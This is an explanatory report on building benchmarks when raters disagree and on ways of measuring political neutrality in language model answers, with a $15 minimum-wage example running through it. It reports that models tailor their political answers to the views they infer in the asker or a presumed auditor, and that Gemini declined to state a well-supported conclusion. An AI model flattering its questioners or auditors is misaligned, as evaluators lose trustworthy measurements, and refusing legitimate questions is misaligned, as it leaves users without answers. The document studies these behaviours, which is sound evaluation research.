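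Nakamura and colleagues argue that a disagreement between a model and a person does not show that the model is wrong. They gave 13 models the same political texts and instructions as the three doctoral students. On the seven concepts where the students agreed more, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, had an average alpha with the students between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven concepts, the students' alpha was only 0.28, and the same models' alpha with the students was between 0.29 and 0.44.

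Models and people also tended to have trouble with the same texts. On the concepts with higher agreement, models matched the third student 89% of the time when the other two students agreed and 66% when they did not. The models also disagreed with each other much more on texts that had divided the students. This supports the view that much of the disagreement came from the texts or the instructions rather than from a weakness of the models.

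The researchers call the models and humans "observationally equivalent", but this applies only to the kind of work they tested. The students were the paper's authors, had no practice with the instructions and did not discuss difficult cases, so a trained team might have agreed more. Omar and colleagues found that models can also fail where people agree. On a dataset about loneliness, people's ratings had an alpha of 0.90, but replacing a person's rating with a model's lowered it to 0.61 at best.

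Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to find unclear items, then reporting a range instead of one score, much like Guerdan and colleagues' partition bound. Reviewing every answer would be slow, so Nakamura's team estimates how many answers are unclear from the models' disagreement and corrects the estimate with a random sample. Suppose the models disagree about 15% of all answers. People review 100 random answers and find 18 unclear, while the models had disagreed about only 13 of those 100. Adding the 5-percentage-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 20%. The random sample is essential because models can all misread an answer in the same way.

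### A procedure for benchmark builders

1. **Decide what the right answer depends on.** Check facts against evidence, and write a rule for questions that have one. Use the raters' distribution as the target only when the aim is to represent their opinions.
2. **Run a pilot.** Have at least ten people rate about 50 varied items, and let them select every option they find reasonable. Ask them to explain some of their disagreements, then fix unclear questions and instructions.
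3. **Choose the measure before buying the rest of the ratings.** For average scores, plan on many items with one rating each. For distributions, plan on at least ten raters per item, but keep enough items to cover the whole subject.
4. **Estimate the budget from the pilot.** Simulate the smallest difference between models that would matter, and keep each rater's judgments together when drawing samples. Korn and Welty's team has released a free simulator.
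5. **Assign the ratings fairly.** Give the same person every model's answer to a question, in random order and without the models' names. Save each individual rating with an anonymous code for the rater.
6. **Test any model judge on about 100 items first.** Compare it with individual people, separately for each important group if there are enough ratings. Include some answers with errors that experts have confirmed, because agreement with ordinary raters will not reveal mistakes they share with the judge.
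7. **Publish separate scores for agreed and disputed items.** Give the uncertainty of each score and the score that a typical human rater would get, and release the individual ratings so that others can apply a different measure.

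## Judging answers to political and moral questions

Whether raising the US minimum wage to $15 an hour would be good policy depends partly on facts, such as how many workers would get a raise and how many would lose their jobs. It also depends on values, such as whether a gain for many workers can justify a loss for a few. A benchmark builder therefore can't write an answer key that every side would accept.

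Suppose that two models give these answers:

- **Answer A:** Yes. It would raise the pay of millions of workers, and research shows that it wouldn't cost any jobs.
- **Answer B:** It would raise the pay of millions of workers, but economists disagree about how many jobs it would cost. Supporters say that anyone who works full time should earn enough to live on. Opponents say that the law shouldn't stop people from taking a job at a wage they accept.

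Most people would probably call B more neutral, but researchers measure neutrality in different ways. The choice of measure matters because in July 2025 the White House required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that it remains unclear how to define such neutrality.

### Accurate facts

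The least controversial standard is to check only the factual claims. Both answers are right about pay. Answer A is wrong about jobs, because studies of minimum wages conflict. An evaluator can check this without having an opinion on the policy. Such checks find many errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error. The study also found that 90% of these answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", but that figure is hard to interpret because it combines three faults.

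The main objection is that an answer can mislead people without saying anything false, as the reply about abortion did. Without its claim about jobs, answer A would make only true factual statements, but it would still leave out the main argument against the policy.

### Balance in the eyes of users

Evaluators can instead ask users whether an answer favors one side. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this with 24 models and 30 political topics, such as whether the US should abolish the death penalty. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments, comparing answers head to head without knowing which models had written them. The best arguments for this standard are that users' perceptions affect whether they trust a model and that AI companies aren't left to decide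 what counts as neutral.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that users saw nearly all the language models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. Users saw about four times as strong a slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. On average, their ratings of models from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

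The Democrats' ratings are important evidence because Republicans' distrust of AI companies can't explain them. In a later round, which Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats still saw a left-wing slant in three of five major models released by late summer 2025. Users rated Grok the most left-wing, although its owner, Elon Musk, often criticizes "woke" AI.

When the researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance, users found the answers less slanted and of higher quality. The instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. A Google model's neutral answer about the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides. But neutral answers also used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from content rather than tone. If tone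 matters a lot, answer A could get a better score just by calling the minimum wage a complex issue.

#### When accurate information seems slanted

Hall warns that users may not see a factually correct answer as neutral. The three researchers don't think this explains their results, because they mostly asked about value conflicts that facts can't resolve. Their argument is strong for questions about the death penalty, where people may agree on the facts and still disagree about the policy. It is weaker for the minimum wage, where people's views depend partly on how they expect it to affect jobs. If new research showed that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate very few jobs, an accurate answer would support one side, and opponents might call it slanted.

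A model can also make the opposite mistake and decline to state a conclusion that the evidence overwhelmingly supports. In February 2024, Google's Gemini declined to say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's tweets had. Hall thinks models should present several perspectives when a question turns on values or the evidence is mixed, but state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. Evaluators can't use perceived slant to determine which kind of question they are judging.

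### Tests by AI companies

AI companies use model judges instead of surveys to test for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
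- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

GPT-4o and o3 had bias scores of 0.107 and 0.138 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was strongest in answers to emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias under the same estimate.

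Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as one for an essay in favor of a $15 minimum wage and one for an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether a model's two responses are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Across 1,350 pairs, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The Claude models had instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions, so the comparison may favor Claude.

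Testing for symmetry lets people judge answers without deciding which policy is right. But it is a poor test when the evidence favors one side, because a model that accurately reported strong evidence for one position and weak evidence for the other could lose points.

#### Can model judges recognize neutrality?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of responses was even-handed, while human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. In some of the models' disagreements, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 passed pairs in which one response seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

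Hall objects to companies using their own models as judges, partly because a model may not detect a bias that it shares. He also reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of Americans who read the same answers. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) gives a possible example of skewed ratings. Three model judges scored a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The left-leaning answer averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. With only one answer of each kind, the "balanced" one may have leaned left, but if it was balanced, zero is the wrong midpoint. In the main test, which used role-play about political conflicts, seven of eight models averaged between 25 and 39. Measured from the balanced answer's score, they would lean left by only 9 to 23 points.

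#### How instructions change the result

The results of such tests can also depend on arbitrary instructions. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a *Washington Post* test that limited answers to 30 words, which would have ruled out answer B. The essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a replication that relaxed the conditions step by step. The table shows how often each model gave only the left-leaning argument.

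| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Replication without any of the *Post*'s instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last step removed questions on which few members of one party hold the view attributed to it, such as whether the US should conquer territory for its resources. This is reasonable, but it changes the questions rather than the models' behavior.

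An answer can also mention both sides and still favor one. Model judges rated the overall leaning of the answers in the last row and placed 67.4% of GPT-5.5's at least somewhat left of center, compared with 15.8% of Claude's. The replication therefore undermines the 80% figure but still shows a moderate lean in GPT-5.5. Developers have nevertheless begun to cite the *Post*'s test. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) uses it to call Palmyra x6 the most even-handed of the models compared, because it presented both sides on 80% of the questions.

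### Matching a population's opinions

Another method is to compare a model's answers to survey questions with the public's. One widely used collection, GlobalOpinionQA, draws on two international surveys. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses a version with 2,088 multiple-choice questions and data on how people in different countries answered them.

Researchers often measure the match with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. With four ordered options, it is

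distance = (|F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + |F₃ − G₃|) / 3

Here F₁ is the share of the model's answers that are the first option, F₂ is the share that are the first or second, and so on. G is the same for people. Suppose that a model always says it would "favor" a $15 minimum wage, and that a survey gives these invented results:

| Group | Strongly favor | Favor | Oppose | Strongly oppose | Distance from the model |
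|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50% | 35% | 10% | 5% | 0.23 |
| Republicans | 10% | 30% | 35% | 25% | 0.32 |

The model is closer to the Democrats. This method's main strength is that it can show whose views a model reflects least. But, as with matching raters, predicting opinions is different from giving a good answer, and someone has to choose which country's opinions to match. The form also can't record answer B, because that answer doesn't pick an option.

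#### Do questionnaires measure the model or its guess about the user?

Audits of political bias use similar questionnaires to place models on a scale from left to right. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether the results depend on who seems to be asking. They gave six models the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, along with two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center. All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires.

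They then repeated the 500 Pew survey questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans, sometimes adding a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." For 30 of the questions, they also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear.

| Who seemed to be asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats | Model thought the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
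|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The models changed their answers strongly when the person asking was a conservative. By Wasserstein distance, this shift was about eight times as large as the one for a progressive. When the researchers didn't say who was asking and had the models describe the person, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure how models adapt to a presumed auditor who expects left-leaning answers.

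There is strong evidence that models adapt their answers to a stated party, although "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could also be read as an instruction to answer like one. The researchers reply that the models predicted an asker would want the Democratic answer even when the prompt had no such sentence. But without that information, a model may predict whichever answer it was going to give anyway.

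The eightfold difference also means less than it seems to, because models that already lean left have little room to move further left. At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the progressive sentence moved models about 58% of the way from their starting point to 100%, and the conservative sentence moved them about 61% of the way to zero.

Another of their results suggests that the presumed auditor explains only a small part of the lean. On the 30 questions, Törnberg and Schimmel also described the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student doing homework. The ordinary American moved the models' answers to the right by 0.035 in Wasserstein distance and the retiree by 0.032, while the student made almost no difference. Describing the asker as a conservative Republican moved them by 0.47. If the models had leaned left mainly to please an academic, replacing the academic with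 a retiree should have had a much larger effect.

A model that seems progressive in an audit may give conservative answers to a user who mentions being a Republican. An audit that asks about the minimum wage should therefore pose the question as several different users. It should also use more than one questionnaire, since *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that measured bias depends on the questionnaire used.

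### Coverage of the reasonable positions

A model could instead aim to include every reasonable position in its answer. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of positions that are acceptable in public debate. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, score it as

coverage = viewpoints represented in the answer / all reasonable viewpoints

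One standard scores an answer by the share of reasonable viewpoints it represents. If there are six reasonable viewpoints on the minimum wage, including letting each state decide and favoring a smaller increase, an answer that represents one scores 0.17 and an answer that represents two scores 0.33. The strongest argument for this standard is that it protects minorities, whose views a centrist answer can omit while still seeming neutral. A weighted version counts each viewpoint by how many people hold it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only the two held by 61% and 5% of participants would score 0.33 without weights and about 0.66 with them.

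To find the viewpoints, the researchers had 1,208 Americans each write their opinions on three of 60 questions about politics, religion, family and other subjects. Participants also voted on each other's statements, and software grouped people who voted alike. Each participant then rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if the people who held that viewpoint rated the answer at least 4 on average.

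The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of them covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. These figures are imprecise for small groups. About 60 people answered each question, so the result for a viewpoint held by 5% of them depends on the ratings of about three people.

Coverage and perceived neutrality may conflict. On 15 questions that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had also used, models with better coverage tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41). But the comparison included only seven models, and the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.89 to 0.50, so it is too early to say that developers have to trade one for the other.

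Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace the human raters on the 15 political questions. They report an average correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated rankings. But each comparison replaced the human ratings of only one model and kept those of the other seven, so the two rankings were bound to be similar. If all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, mainly because Gemini ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people ranked it seventh.

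#### Adding viewpoints doesn't always help

The main objection to scoring coverage is that a model can improve its score by adding more views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that evaluators must also check whether people support each view or consider it defensible. Deciding which views qualify is itself a political choice.

An answer can also cover a view unfairly. If answer B gave supporters five paragraphs and opponents one short sentence at the end, both views might still count as covered. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) therefore also measures how much priority each argument gets, how fully the answer develops it, and where it appears.

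The newest benchmark, from *DOCKET* (2026), takes its viewpoints from public comments on proposed US federal regulations. A model writes its own critique of a rule, and the researchers compare its claims with those of real commenters. When GPT-4o mini and a commenter addressed the same topic, they agreed 68% of the time if the commenter represented government and 38% if the commenter represented labor. These percentages leave out topics that the model never raised, and people who comment on regulations may not be typical of everyone the rules affect.

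### Approval across opposing groups

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes choosing the answer that people on opposing sides approve of equally, at the highest level they can reach together. He calls this maximum equal approval. Suppose that supporters and opponents of a $15 minimum wage rate answers A and B and a refusal to discuss the subject:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
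|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 25% |
| B | 66% | 64% |
| Refusal | 30% | 30% |

Both sides approve of the refusal equally, but both like B better, so the rule eliminates the refusal first. B then wins because it has a smaller approval gap than the other remaining answer. Stray defends the rule by arguing that people in conflict need a source of information that both sides trust. The rule also treats opponents with equal respect without assuming that their arguments are equally good.

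Stray and colleagues tested the idea with 7,434 Americans and 20 disputed issues, including abortion and gun control. They took 10 questions on each issue from Reddit posts and collected eight answers to every question. Five were the default answers of different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, which were two answers that each argued for one side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. Participants stated their position on an issue, then read one answer and rated it.

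Balanced answers met the standard most often. Approval of them differed by less than 5% on average between the two sides, and was less than 10% lower than people's approval of answers that took their own side. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval from liberals on average, but Grok's did not. Answers to politically charged questions got less approval.

These averages are more reliable than the results for particular answers, because 29,736 ratings of 1,600 answers is only about 19 per answer, or nine or ten from each side if the sides are equal in size. Participants were also rating answers to questions they hadn't asked. A user who wants a recommendation on the minimum wage might find answer B evasive.

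The study also can't show that people distinguish fairness from approval, because participants' ratings of whether they approved of each answer, whether it was fair, whether it was biased and whether it included their view were strongly correlated. Stray originally proposed asking people only whether an answer fairly includes their perspective among others. He expects approval to be low on very divisive subjects, however careful the answer is, because partisans tend to see even balanced reporting as biased.

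The most serious objection is that an answer can gain equal approval from both sides by leaving out a fact that one side dislikes. Stray replies that if both sides value accuracy, neither will approve of an answer that omits important evidence. That may be too optimistic, since people can have prior beliefs about the facts as well as the policy. The study avoided much of this problem by asking about values, such as whether to favor carbon taxes, rather than about facts, such as whether the climate is changing. For a question about the minimum wage, an evaluator would first have to check the claims about pay and jobs, then compare approval only among the answers that pass.
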